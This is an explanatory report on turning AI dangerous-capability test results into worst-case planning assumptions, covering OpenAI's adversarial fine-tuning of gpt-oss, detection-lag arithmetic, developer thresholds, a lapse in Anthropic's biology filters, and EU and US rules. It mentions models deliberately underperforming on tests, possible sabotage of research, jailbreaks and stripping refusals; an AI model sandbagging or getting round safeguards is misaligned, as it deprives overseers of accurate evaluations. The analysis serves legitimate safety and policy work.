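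Deliberate underperformance would also invalidate the sampling arithmetic. If a model is failing on purpose, an evaluator who sees it fail 60,000 times instead of 60 still can't infer how well it would perform if it tried.

### OpenAI's attempt to measure a worst case

In 2025 OpenAI was preparing to release gpt-oss, an open-weight model. Once such a model is public, the developer cannot withdraw it or add new safeguards to every copy. Testing only the planned release would have shown little about the versions other people might make from it. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI therefore modified the model as an attacker might, removing its tendency to refuse and training it further to make it as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity.

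OpenAI's researchers assumed an attacker who has technical expertise, can collect specialist data and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but cannot build a comparable model from scratch. Few criminals fit that description, and the researchers also had OpenAI's own training methods, so they had a real advantage over most of the people they were worried about.

Wallace and colleagues used three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, to show what attackers could already download. They used OpenAI's closed model o3 as a reference point for danger because the company had already judged it to be below the "High" level in its safety framework. For biology, "High" means that a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.

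In biology, the modified gpt-oss scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's own tests and below it on the rest. On four tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model with web access. It was worse than human experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols. In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. The modified model did no better than o3 on any test, and every model scored zero in the simulated networks unless it received hints. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to existing biological capabilities, and released it.

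This is much stronger evidence than a test of the unmodified model, because the researchers deliberately attempted what they feared others would do. It is still a lower bound. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited, their tools were simple, and more elaborate software might have drawn out more capability. Most of their biology tests were harmless stand-ins for steps on the way to a weapon. They left out self-improvement, the third risk that OpenAI's framework tracked, because they thought the model was far from dangerous in that area.

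The cybersecurity result is the less certain of the two. Many of the model's failures had little to do with hacking. It managed its time badly, struggled with its tools and gave up on promising approaches. Better scaffolds might fix these faults without retraining the model. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) also points to a different conclusion, reporting that an agent's score on another set of hacking exercises rose significantly with only eight hours of computing on a high-end AI chip. The two findings may be compatible, because OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to work as an agent, which would leave less for further training to add.

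Wallace and colleagues did not modify the rival open-weight models the way they modified gpt-oss, so they underestimated what attackers could already do. This made gpt-oss seem to add more danger than it did, which is the safer error in a study of marginal risk. The comparison with o3 could understate the danger, because if OpenAI judged o3 too leniently, it would have judged gpt-oss too leniently as well.

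The result can also become outdated as methods improve, and OpenAI cannot recall gpt-oss if that happens. An open model's original margin therefore has to be large enough to allow for later improvements.

### How late will the alarm be?

If tests give only a lower bound, developers can allow for the error by acting before measured ability reaches the dangerous level. To choose this safety margin, they need some idea of how far measured ability lags behind true ability. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) gives a simple mathematical model of that lag.

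They place all dangers on a single scale. A model has a true level y, which evaluators cannot see, and the estimate is the highest level that any test has detected. Tests never give false alarms in this model, so the estimate is never too high. How far it falls short depends on the sensitivity of the tests, k, which measures how readily they detect danger at each level. If k is the same at every level, the probability that the tests have detected danger of at least level a is

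P = 1 − exp(−k(y − a))

for any a below y. On average, the estimate soon settles at about 1/k below the truth.

Bova and colleagues illustrate this with a scale from 0 to 10 and a danger threshold at 5. One set of tests detects the crossing half a level late on average. Another set, a quarter as sensitive, detects it one and a half levels late and has a nearly 10% chance of never detecting it. If evaluators also neglect to build tests for levels above 6, that chance rises to about 40%. If the threshold lies in the neglected region, both sets miss the crossing more than 80% of the time.

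The formula also shows how much an earlier alarm would help. The table gives the chance that the alarm has already sounded when the model's true ability reaches the danger threshold of 5, for the sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 from the two illustrations.

| Alarm set at level | More sensitive tests (k = 2) | Less sensitive tests (k = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (no margin) | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 86% | 39% |
| 3 | 98% | 63% |
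| 2 | over 99% | 78% |

An alarm set at the dangerous level itself always comes too late. For a 95% chance of warning in time, it has to be set about 3/k levels lower, where k measures how sensitive the tests are. That margin is 1.5 levels for the more sensitive tests and 6 levels for the less sensitive ones. A margin can make up for the limits of moderately good tests, but no margin is large enough for poor ones, because 6 levels is more than the whole distance from zero to the threshold.

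The numbers are invented, and Bova and colleagues say that real sensitivities will usually be difficult to estimate. Real dangers also do not lie on a single scale. The formula would understate the risk from a model that underperforms on purpose, because the tests might lose sensitivity where it matters most. Even so, the formula gives evaluators a quantity they could try to measure instead of a vague instruction to be cautious. For example, they could retest old models with the latest tools and record how much the original tests missed.

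### What justifies the size of a margin?

A developer can build in a margin by setting an early-warning level below the dangerous one, testing again at fixed intervals, or multiplying the measured ability by a safety factor.

An early-warning level is easy to explain and gives the developer time to prepare safeguards. To justify where it sets the level, the developer has to show that the tests would reliably detect when a model reaches it and, as with Barnett and Thiergart's precursors, that there would then be enough time to act before a model reaches the dangerous level. Past models can provide some evidence for both. A level has no such support if the developer chose it because it is a round number or because the current model falls just short of it.

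Developers can account for growth in ability by retesting, and the faster ability is growing, the more often they should retest. AISI's earlier estimate, made with the small token budget, was that the time horizon of the best models on hacking tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is about 2.4-fold growth in six months. With the larger budget, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper for models from the past year. If that shortens the doubling time to about 2.9 months, the horizon grows about fourfold in six months. A developer who tests twice a year would then need at least a fourfold margin just to cover growth between tests.

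Developers must separately decide what should prompt a retest. If they retest when training compute grows, they can catch a much larger model before release, but they will miss improvements in the tools around an existing one, such as the new adapter that took GPT-6 Astra from 63% to 99% with no new training. If they retest on a fixed schedule, they will eventually catch such changes, but this may be too slow if a company trains a far more capable model between tests. Developers therefore have reason to use both rules.

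Safety factors, which HSE uses in its limits for toxic substances, come from toxicology. Toxicologists commonly take the highest dose that caused no observed harm in animals and divide it by 100 to find a dose that should be safe for people. One factor of ten allows for people being more sensitive than the animals, and another for some people being more sensitive than others. The tens are conventional round numbers, but each accounts for a specific gap in the evidence. Toxicologists can check them against substances that have been studied in both animals and people.

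AI developers can do something similar where ability has a natural scale, such as hours of work. Suppose a developer tests a model on hacking tasks with AISI's smaller token budget and measures a time horizon of two hours. The developer could multiply this by seven to allow for the larger budget and by four to allow for six months of progress, which gives 56 hours. It would then ask whether a model that can handle 56-hour tasks would be dangerous.

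The factor of seven in this illustration comes from only one set of hacking tasks, and the HealthBench result suggests the right factor for other skills could be close to one. Better tools, fine-tuning and deliberate underperformance would each need a factor too. Multiplying all the factors together could exaggerate the danger, since better tools and more computing time may unlock many of the same tasks. It also makes little sense to divide a benchmark score of 60% by ten, because the difficulty of the remaining questions is not spread evenly.

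Even so, a factor with a stated reason is easier to criticise and correct than an unexplained judgement that the model is "well below" a threshold. It also makes the drawback of caution visible. Evaluators who know less about what their tests miss need a wider margin, so ordinary improvement brings models within it sooner.

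## How do developers' thresholds turn results into assumptions?

A capability threshold mostly describes an attack. Before anyone runs a test, the developer has chosen the attacker, the attacker's resources, the weapon or target, and how bad the outcome would be. The test result then determines only whether the worst-case assumption should include that attack.

### The attack behind the threshold

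Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December.

One threshold covers known weapons. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and use it. The other covers novel weapons made by a well-resourced team, perhaps with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. A model crosses it if it can replace the world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, whom the team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic has in mind weapons whose consequences could be comparable to those of COVID-19, or worse.

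A model that explains routine laboratory work could greatly improve a graduate's chances but barely help a team of PhDs, so Anthropic tests for the two scenarios separately. For the novel-weapons threshold, it tested whether Claude Opus 4.8 could design RNA sequences, and whether the model could predict if altered shells of AAV, a harmless virus used in gene therapy, would still package their genetic cargo.

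The type of attacker a developer assumes also affects its safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic decided that its security standard need not protect against sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the known-weapons scenario involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they would more likely get one through a universal jailbreak (a reusable trick for defeating safeguards) than through theft. This reasoning doesn't apply to novel weapons, where one capable team with a stolen model could be enough. For that scenario, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt much stronger security, but it does not promise to do so alone. It plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use and to advise policymakers on the most worrying routes to a weapon.

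OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them during development too. The blog ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, quotes the High threshold for biology, which counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice. OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic compares against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Fixed dates keep the baseline from rising with each new model, which prevents the "boiling frog" problem.

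OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity doesn't specify an attacker. A model reaches the threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from a general instruction. Since the model needs so little help, the attacker could be almost anyone.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a biological threshold for attackers with low to medium resources. The company sets a lower "alert threshold" as an early warning. In August 2025, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold, and Google added safeguards while it investigated whether the model had reached the full threshold.

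| Threshold | Harm | Attacker | Main evidence | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | A chemical or biological weapon that could do catastrophic damage | People with basic technical training | Biology tests, uplift trials, expert opinion | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Filters on dangerous requests, security against opportunistic theft |
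| Anthropic, novel weapons | A new weapon that could do as much damage as COVID-19, or more | A well-resourced team | Biological design tests, expert opinion | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Equally strong filters on more kinds of use |
| OpenAI, biology, High | A known biological or chemical threat | Anyone with basic relevant training | Automated tests, expert assessment | Company leaders, with advice from an internal safety group | Safeguards before release |
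| OpenAI, cybersecurity, Critical | Attacks on many well-defended critical systems | Unspecified | Automated tests, expert assessment | Company leaders, with advice from an internal safety group | Safeguards during development as well |
| Google DeepMind, biology | Additional harm on a severe scale | People with low to medium resources | Early-warning tests | Internal governance bodies | A safety case before general release |

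All three companies judge their own models. At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, see each decision, but the company needs their approval only if its case relies heavily on marginal risk.

### From "until shown" to "unless ruled out"

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, specified the tests in advance. In October 2024 the company replaced them with a requirement to make a positive case that each model is far enough from the thresholds. It said that fixed tests could miss new risks or trigger safeguards too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand.

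This reversed the default from assuming that a capability is absent until a model demonstrates it to assuming that it is present unless the developer makes a positive case for its absence.

In the invented example from the first section, the probability of the dangerous capability was still 29% after a failed test. A developer who waits for proof of the capability would not plan for the harm, while one who wants the probability below 5% would.

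The right cut-off depends on the costs. Suppose safeguards cost C and would prevent an expected loss of L if the model has the capability. If p is the probability that it does, the safeguards are worth having when

p × L > C, or equivalently p > C/L.

If safeguards cost a twentieth of the loss they would prevent, they are justified when the probability that the model has the dangerous capability is above 5%. For a weapon that could start a pandemic, the loss is so large that even a small probability can justify expensive safeguards. The same caution would be harder to defend for a modest harm. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI attaches a probability to "cannot rule out" in its framework, so outsiders cannot tell whether the phrase means a 3% chance or a 30% one.

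### Anthropic's decision in May 2025

Claude Opus 4 was the first release changed by Anthropic's new default. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction. The company had been able to rule out this capability for every earlier model, but not for Claude Opus 4.

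Opus 4 did better on biology tests than those models. In one uplift trial, people who used it to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high as people with only the internet. Nobody knew whether better plans on paper would lead to a working weapon. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer clearly rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, though it did not conclude that the model had done so. It released Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, which included classifiers (smaller AI systems that check conversations and block dangerous ones) and stronger security against theft.

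Under the new default, Anthropic still based its assumptions about each model on test results, but a less alarming result was now enough for it to include the harm in its worst case. It ruled out Opus 4 having reached the next threshold up, and it released a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, without the extra protections on the same day as Opus 4.

### OpenAI's precautionary classifications

In June 2025 OpenAI announced that its models were approaching the High level in biology. The next month it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as High and activated the safeguards for that level.

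OpenAI started planning even earlier for cybersecurity risks. Axios (2025) reported in *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* that GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI expected the trend to continue and began planning as though each new model could reach the High level. The trend justified preparing, although rising scores on practice exercises are weak evidence of when a model will be able to attack real systems.

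OpenAI made its strongest precautionary decision in August 2026, while it was still developing GPT-6 Astra. After a few days of striking test results, and after consulting experts, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its stricter security rules and extended its monitoring of the model. Many of these workloads were still on hold on 18 August, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

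OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded from further tests that the model did meet the Critical threshold. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release, with stronger protections against harmful hacking. OpenAI had acted on suspicion, restricting its own work on Astra more than three weeks before it was confident of the result.

The question is much harder to settle in biology. Evaluators can test whether a model finds a flaw in real software, but for weapons they have only harmless substitutes. A precautionary assumption about biology can therefore last for years without anyone learning whether it was true. During that time, another high score on the same kind of test changes little because the safeguards are already on, and the tests that matter are those for the next threshold up.

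### Why Anthropic moved to written risk reports

Anthropic soon had the same difficulty with its threshold for automated AI research. In February 2026 it wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out confidently that a model had reached this threshold, and that doing so required more subjective judgements than it would like. It did not want to rely on those judgements alone, so it published a written assessment of the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work.

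Two weeks later, version 3 of the policy made written assessments the main way of reporting risk. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, describing the threats, test results, safeguards and remaining risk. It also has to explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. It no longer lists the exact controls that future models will need, because it found such lists "overly rigid". It also doesn't name the tests that will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, because it doesn't think anyone can yet specify them well in advance.

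Competition was another reason for the rewrite. Anthropic had previously promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what other companies did. It now argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would determine how fast AI advances. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

Later test results strengthened the case for written reports. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) quotes Anthropic's August report on the unreleased Model 2, in which the company said it was less confident in its assessment than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models. A rule based on those scores would have stopped working. A written argument can include other evidence, such as how Anthropic's own researchers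 use the model, and readers can challenge each step.

It is also harder to hold a company to an argument than to a number. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research group GovAI welcomes the new reports as more transparent but notes that they still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose. It also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, it would rather a company be honest about its constraints than retain commitments it won't follow.

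External review can make up for some of this. For example, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that Anthropic's first report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. But Anthropic requires a full external review only when a report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and also leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review at other times, but it did not request one for the August report.

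### When the threshold itself changes

In May 2026, Anthropic changed its novel-weapons threshold from a model that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers to one that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The Next Web (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported that in August Anthropic acknowledged its models might give these attackers significant uplift, but concluded that the models did not meet the new threshold.

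Anthropic said it changed the wording to better match the threat it is worried about. This aim is reasonable, because a model that halves the time a weapons team spends reading papers helps the team significantly but may do little to make a catastrophe more likely. Still, the old wording would have made it much harder for Anthropic to set the novel-weapons scenario aside.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) accepts that replacing experts is a reasonable main scenario, but objects to considering only that route. For instance, a model might speed up a team of ordinary scientists so much that the team could try many more designs, even if the model didn't match a leading specialist at any step. thezvi also expects developers to change a threshold, or find another way around it, whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. Developers made these commitments in advance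 because they might be tempted to rationalise when a release was close.

That criticism applies more to the companies' rules than to their decisions so far. thezvi thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good choices about which models to release, and expects them to act if a model is obviously dangerous but technically below a threshold. But if outsiders have to trust a company's judgement both when a model crosses a threshold and when it doesn't, the threshold gives them little extra assurance. Anthropic could answer much of the objection by assessing each new model against both the old and new wording, so readers could see how much the conclusion depended on the change.

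### When the filters were off

Once a developer assumes that a model can help make a weapon, it can no longer argue that the model is safe because it lacks that ability, so itsAI safety case depends on the safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) disclosed how badly safeguards can fail even when the developer has made the right assumption.

Anthropic introduced its blocking classifiers for biological weapons in May 2025, but until April 2026 they did not run on the platforms where outside contractors talked to its models and gave feedback for training. The Next Web reported that roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Most could hold open-ended conversations with the models. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the classifiers and the logging that would have sent suspicious conversations to reviewers.

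The contractors' employers, not Anthropic, had vetted them. Many of these firms did not screen people well enough to stop even the attackers in the known-weapons scenario. Anthropic thought someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job as a red-teamer.

When Anthropic discovered the gap, it had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and 757 of these came from Anthropic's own teams. Of the other 440, 378 came from deliberate red-teaming and 62 did not. Staff read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the red-teaming group. They found a few conversations with possible harmful uses but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

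This is reassuring about the 62 transcripts that staff read in full. It is weaker evidence about the red-teaming transcripts, where Anthropic thought an attacker could have hidden. If 34 of those 378 transcripts had contained real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all of them about 5% of the time. A reader might also struggle to tell an attacker from a red-teamer, since both would ask for the same things. The whole review also depended on Sonnet 5 first recognising dangerous conversations.

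Anthropic had published its February risk report while the filters were still off, without considering the contractor platforms as a source of risk. In August it raised its estimate of the February risk from "very low" to "low". The models' abilities had not changed, and no capability test could have revealed the mistake. Anthropic also wrote that the discovery made it more likely that similar problems existed elsewhere. It had already found one such problem, in which a few contractors exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these models included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, without the biological filters.

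Companies put a lot of effort into testing whether someone can trick a classifier into allowing a dangerous request, but in this case nobody needed to. A developer could look for such gaps by regularly testing every route people use to reach the model, including those for contractors and staff, with harmless requests that should trigger the filter.

Developers also have reasons to make the filters less strict. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic describes retraining a classifier to block far fewer harmless biology questions, which helps researchers who ask about their work. The company checked that the new version still generally blocked harmful requests. But every such revision changes what an attacker can ask, so the developer has to test the filter again as carefully as it tested the model.

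## How do government testing and law use the results?

Different parts of government do some of the work that developers do under their own frameworks. Some agencies test models, some laws define how many casualties make a harm catastrophic, and some officials restrict a model's release. Test results can set a legal worst-case assumption only if someone specifies which results make which harms credible and what must happen in response.

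### What government testers measure

Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models for dangerous abilities in areas such as biology and hacking. They are part of the British government's technology department and the US Commerce Department, respectively, but neither is a regulator. Developers have mostly given them access by voluntary agreement.

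The British and American AI safety institutes both publish measurements of what models can do. The British institute reports the length of the hacking tasks a model can complete. When the two institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in December 2024, they reported that it solved 45% of a set of 40 hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best of the other models they tested. They did not say what score would be dangerous, and OpenAI decided for itself whether to release the model.

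Leaving the decision to others has an advantage, because an agency that doesn't sell models has no commercial reason to hope for a low score. But a measurement without a threshold doesn't settle what anyone should plan for. Two companies could accept the same result and still disagree about whether it makes an attack on a water supplier credible.

The European Commission's AI Office oversees general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. SecureBio (2026) announced that the Office had chosen it to develop evaluations of biological threats, as part of a consortium led by the research group FAR.AI. SecureBio had already won a similar contract from CAISI, and OpenAI used some of its tests on gpt-oss. If governments and companies share a supplier, their results should be easier to compare, but they may all miss the threats that the supplier overlooks.

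### The EU's procedure for judging a risk

The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms specific to such models. Companies can sign a voluntary code to help show that they comply. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a procedure that signatories must complete before putting a model on the market.

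A signatory starts by listing the risks. Four are always on the list:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- humans losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

Under the Code, a company can't drop any of these four risks from consideration just because its model scored low on a test. Test results do help decide whether a risk is acceptable, so the Code uses anchoring only in part. The company must also look for other risks, taking into account where AI research is heading as well as what current models can do.

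Next, the company develops "appropriate systemic risk scenarios" for each risk. The Code doesn't specify how many scenarios to write, how skilled the attacker should be, or how many people the attack might kill. It is much more specific about theft of the model. Signatories must protect against outsiders comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months, up to €1 million and no existing access to the company. They must also consider insiders, some of whom Anthropic had left out of its security standard two months before the Code appeared. The Code has no equivalent description of someone trying to make a pathogen, so one company could plan for a biology graduate and another for a well-funded team.

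The company then runs "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations", including open-ended tests that might uncover abilities nobody thought to look for. Its evaluators must at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in the relevant scenario, and minimise the risk that the model deliberately underperforms. Matching attackers is a weaker standard than Barnett and Thiergart's, which requires evaluators to be better than attackers. It also doesn't allow for attackers' methods improving after release, so the company has to account for that elsewhere.

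Evaluators need enough time, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most risks. In most cases the company must also bring in independent evaluators. If it searches early and still can't find qualified ones, it may proceed without them but has to count their absence as extra uncertainty.

The company uses the scenarios, test results and other evidence to estimate how likely and how severe the harm is. It may express the estimate in numbers or as a label such as "moderate".

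To decide whether a risk is acceptable, the company defines risk tiers, which are compulsory for the four risks that are always on the list. The tiers must be "defined in terms of model capabilities" and "measurable", and must include at least one that the model has not reached. This last requirement is useful when tests saturate, because a company whose model gets every question right needs a tier above that level and a harder test to measure it.

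The company must also apply a safety margin. In setting it, the company considers how much the model might improve after the assessment, how much the tests might have missed, and whether attackers could get around the safeguards. The Code mentions the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" as one kind of evidence. This would help estimate how far tests tend to lag behind a model's true ability, which is an input to Bova and colleagues' formula.

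The Code requires only that the margin be "appropriate" and doesn't give a number, so a company could defend multiplying its measurement by either three or five to allow for error. Suppose it sets a tier at hacking tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours, and its model can handle 10-hour tasks. Multiplying by three gives 30 hours, which puts the model below the tier. Multiplying by five gives 50 hours, so the company has to treat the model as having reached the tier.

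Signatories may proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. Otherwise they have to add safeguards, restrict the model or withhold it, and then assess it again. They send the AI Office a report that explains the margin and what would make their reasoning invalid. The Office can later check whether the reasoning still holds, for instance if someone publishes a much better method of drawing out the model's abilities. But the company still chooses the scenario, tier and margin behind its conclusion.

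### Models similar to ones already accepted

A signatory can avoid some of this work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The signatory must not foresee any materially different scenario for the new model, and the new model's scores on quick benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The signatory must also know of no difference between the models, such as a new tool or weaker safeguards, that would materially increase the risk. If the new model meets these conditions, the signatory doesn't have to bring in independent evaluators for that risk.

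This saves effort on models that add little danger, but it relies on a sound choice of reference model. A model can serve as the reference if it has completed the full assessment. It can also qualify if it was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, as long as the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. An older model can therefore be the standard of safety without having passed the Code's assessment.

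Saturation could also undermine the comparison. If both models score 98% on an easy benchmark, the new one may still be much better at harder tasks. Companies may also disregard "minor increases" in ability that don't materially increase the risk. The definitions don't prevent a company from comparing each model with the one before it, provided each completes the full process, so small increases could add up to a large one (the "boiling frog" problem). The AI Office could prevent this by requiring comparison with the first model in the series as well as the latest.

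In another comparison, the Code exempts a company from protecting a model against theft if the model is less capable than one anyone can download. This is more reasonable, because a thief would gain little. But a model that is weaker overall could be stronger in biology, so the company should compare the abilities that matter for each harm.

### Making biological results comparable

GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (October 2026) concludes that evaluations are hard to compare across providers because companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats.

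The choice of baseline alone can change the reported result. Suppose 10% of novices can complete a laboratory task with the tools of 2021, 20% with the AI models of 2023, and 30% with a new model. A company that uses the first baseline, as OpenAI does for biology, would report that its model triples the success rate. A company that uses the second, which is closer to Anthropic's baseline for novel weapons, would report that its model raises the rate by half. A regulator who saw only those two results might think the companies had tested very different models.

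GovAI also found that companies mostly evaluate the version they sell to the public. They pay less consistent attention to other versions, such as those offered through trusted access programmes, which can place fewer restrictions on approved users. GovAI found too that regulators can't easily see how companies monitor and respond to worrying findings before and after release.

GovAI makes nine recommendations and gives priority to five areas:

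1. Evaluate the biological risks of trusted access.
2. Set up procedures for monitoring models after release, escalating concerns and reporting incidents.
3. Report how well safeguards work and how well they withstand attempts at biological misuse.
4. Match each capability threshold to a named response.
5. Report biological uplift in a standard format.

The fourth recommendation would do most to turn test results into planning assumptions, because it would require companies to say in advance what they will do when a model reaches a threshold. A standard format would help only if companies also report results against a common baseline. In the example, the regulator could interpret the two figures if both companies also published their raw success rates. The gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms shows why evaluators should look beyond the public product. Some of GovAI's recommendations depend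 on new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code.

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

Unlike the EU Code, California and New York set a numerical threshold for severity. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers foreseeable and material risks that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025).

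The harm has to come from a single incident, so a thousand separate frauds costing $1 million each would not count, even though they total $1 billion. The incident also has to involve certain kinds of model behaviour. In its analysis of the bill, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists "expert-level" assistance, for example with a biological weapon, as one of these.

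SB 53's thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage do not depend on test results. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Brookings, a Washington think tank, estimated that this covers five to eight companies. Each must publish a framework describing how it identifies, assesses and reduces catastrophic risks.

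New York's RAISE Act is not yet in force. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley. The final version adopts California's definition of catastrophic risk and requires the same frameworks as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. An earlier version set the threshold at 100 people instead of 50, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

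The law firm Davis Polk notes that under both laws, developers explain their own approach to setting thresholds for catastrophic risk. So the legislature decides how much harm is catastrophic, and the company decides which ability could cause that much harm and how to test for it. This division makes some sense, because legislators are well placed to decide what society should tolerate, while suitable tests change too quickly to write into a statute. But a company could publish a framework with thresholds that are far too high and still comply. New York's new oversight office can make rules, so it might eventually be able to ask for more.

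### A threshold set by the NSA

The US government began to set its own capability threshold on 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, determines the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

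The order also directed agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can help choose which partners get it early. The order states that this section does not authorise a mandatory licence or any other requirement for government permission before release.

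This is closer to pure anchoring than the state laws are, because the government uses a test of ability to decide which models to treat as special. But it applies only to cyber capabilities and doesn't specify how much damage an attack might do. Covered models don't automatically need stronger safeguards.

| Rule | Harm it covers | Who sets the capability threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Four named risks, plus any others the company identifies | The company | Voluntary way to help show compliance with the AI Act |
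| California's SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | The company | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Same definition as SB 53 | The company | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Executive Order 14409 | No stated level of harm; the benchmark covers cyber capabilities | The NSA director | Voluntary framework, unpublished as of October 2026 |

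The government has good reasons to keep the test questions secret. Developers could train models on published questions, which might also reveal useful methods of attack. These reasons don't justify keeping the whole framework secret, because the government could describe in general terms what a covered model can do, as OpenAI does for its Critical threshold, without releasing the questions.

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it. Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that Protect Democracy, a non-profit, is suing to enforce its request for information about the framework. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covers and who has access to it.

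### The controls on two Anthropic models

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including Anthropic's non-citizen employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not easily restrict access by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known use of export-control powers of this kind.

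The government released no evaluation to justify the decision. It had not disclosed the order itself either, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. In June, outsiders got most of their information from Anthropic, which said officials had given it "verbal evidence of a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and no detailed written support. A narrow jailbreak works only for certain requests. A cybersecurity chief executive who had seen the research told Fortune (2026) that it wasn't geared towards offensive purposes.

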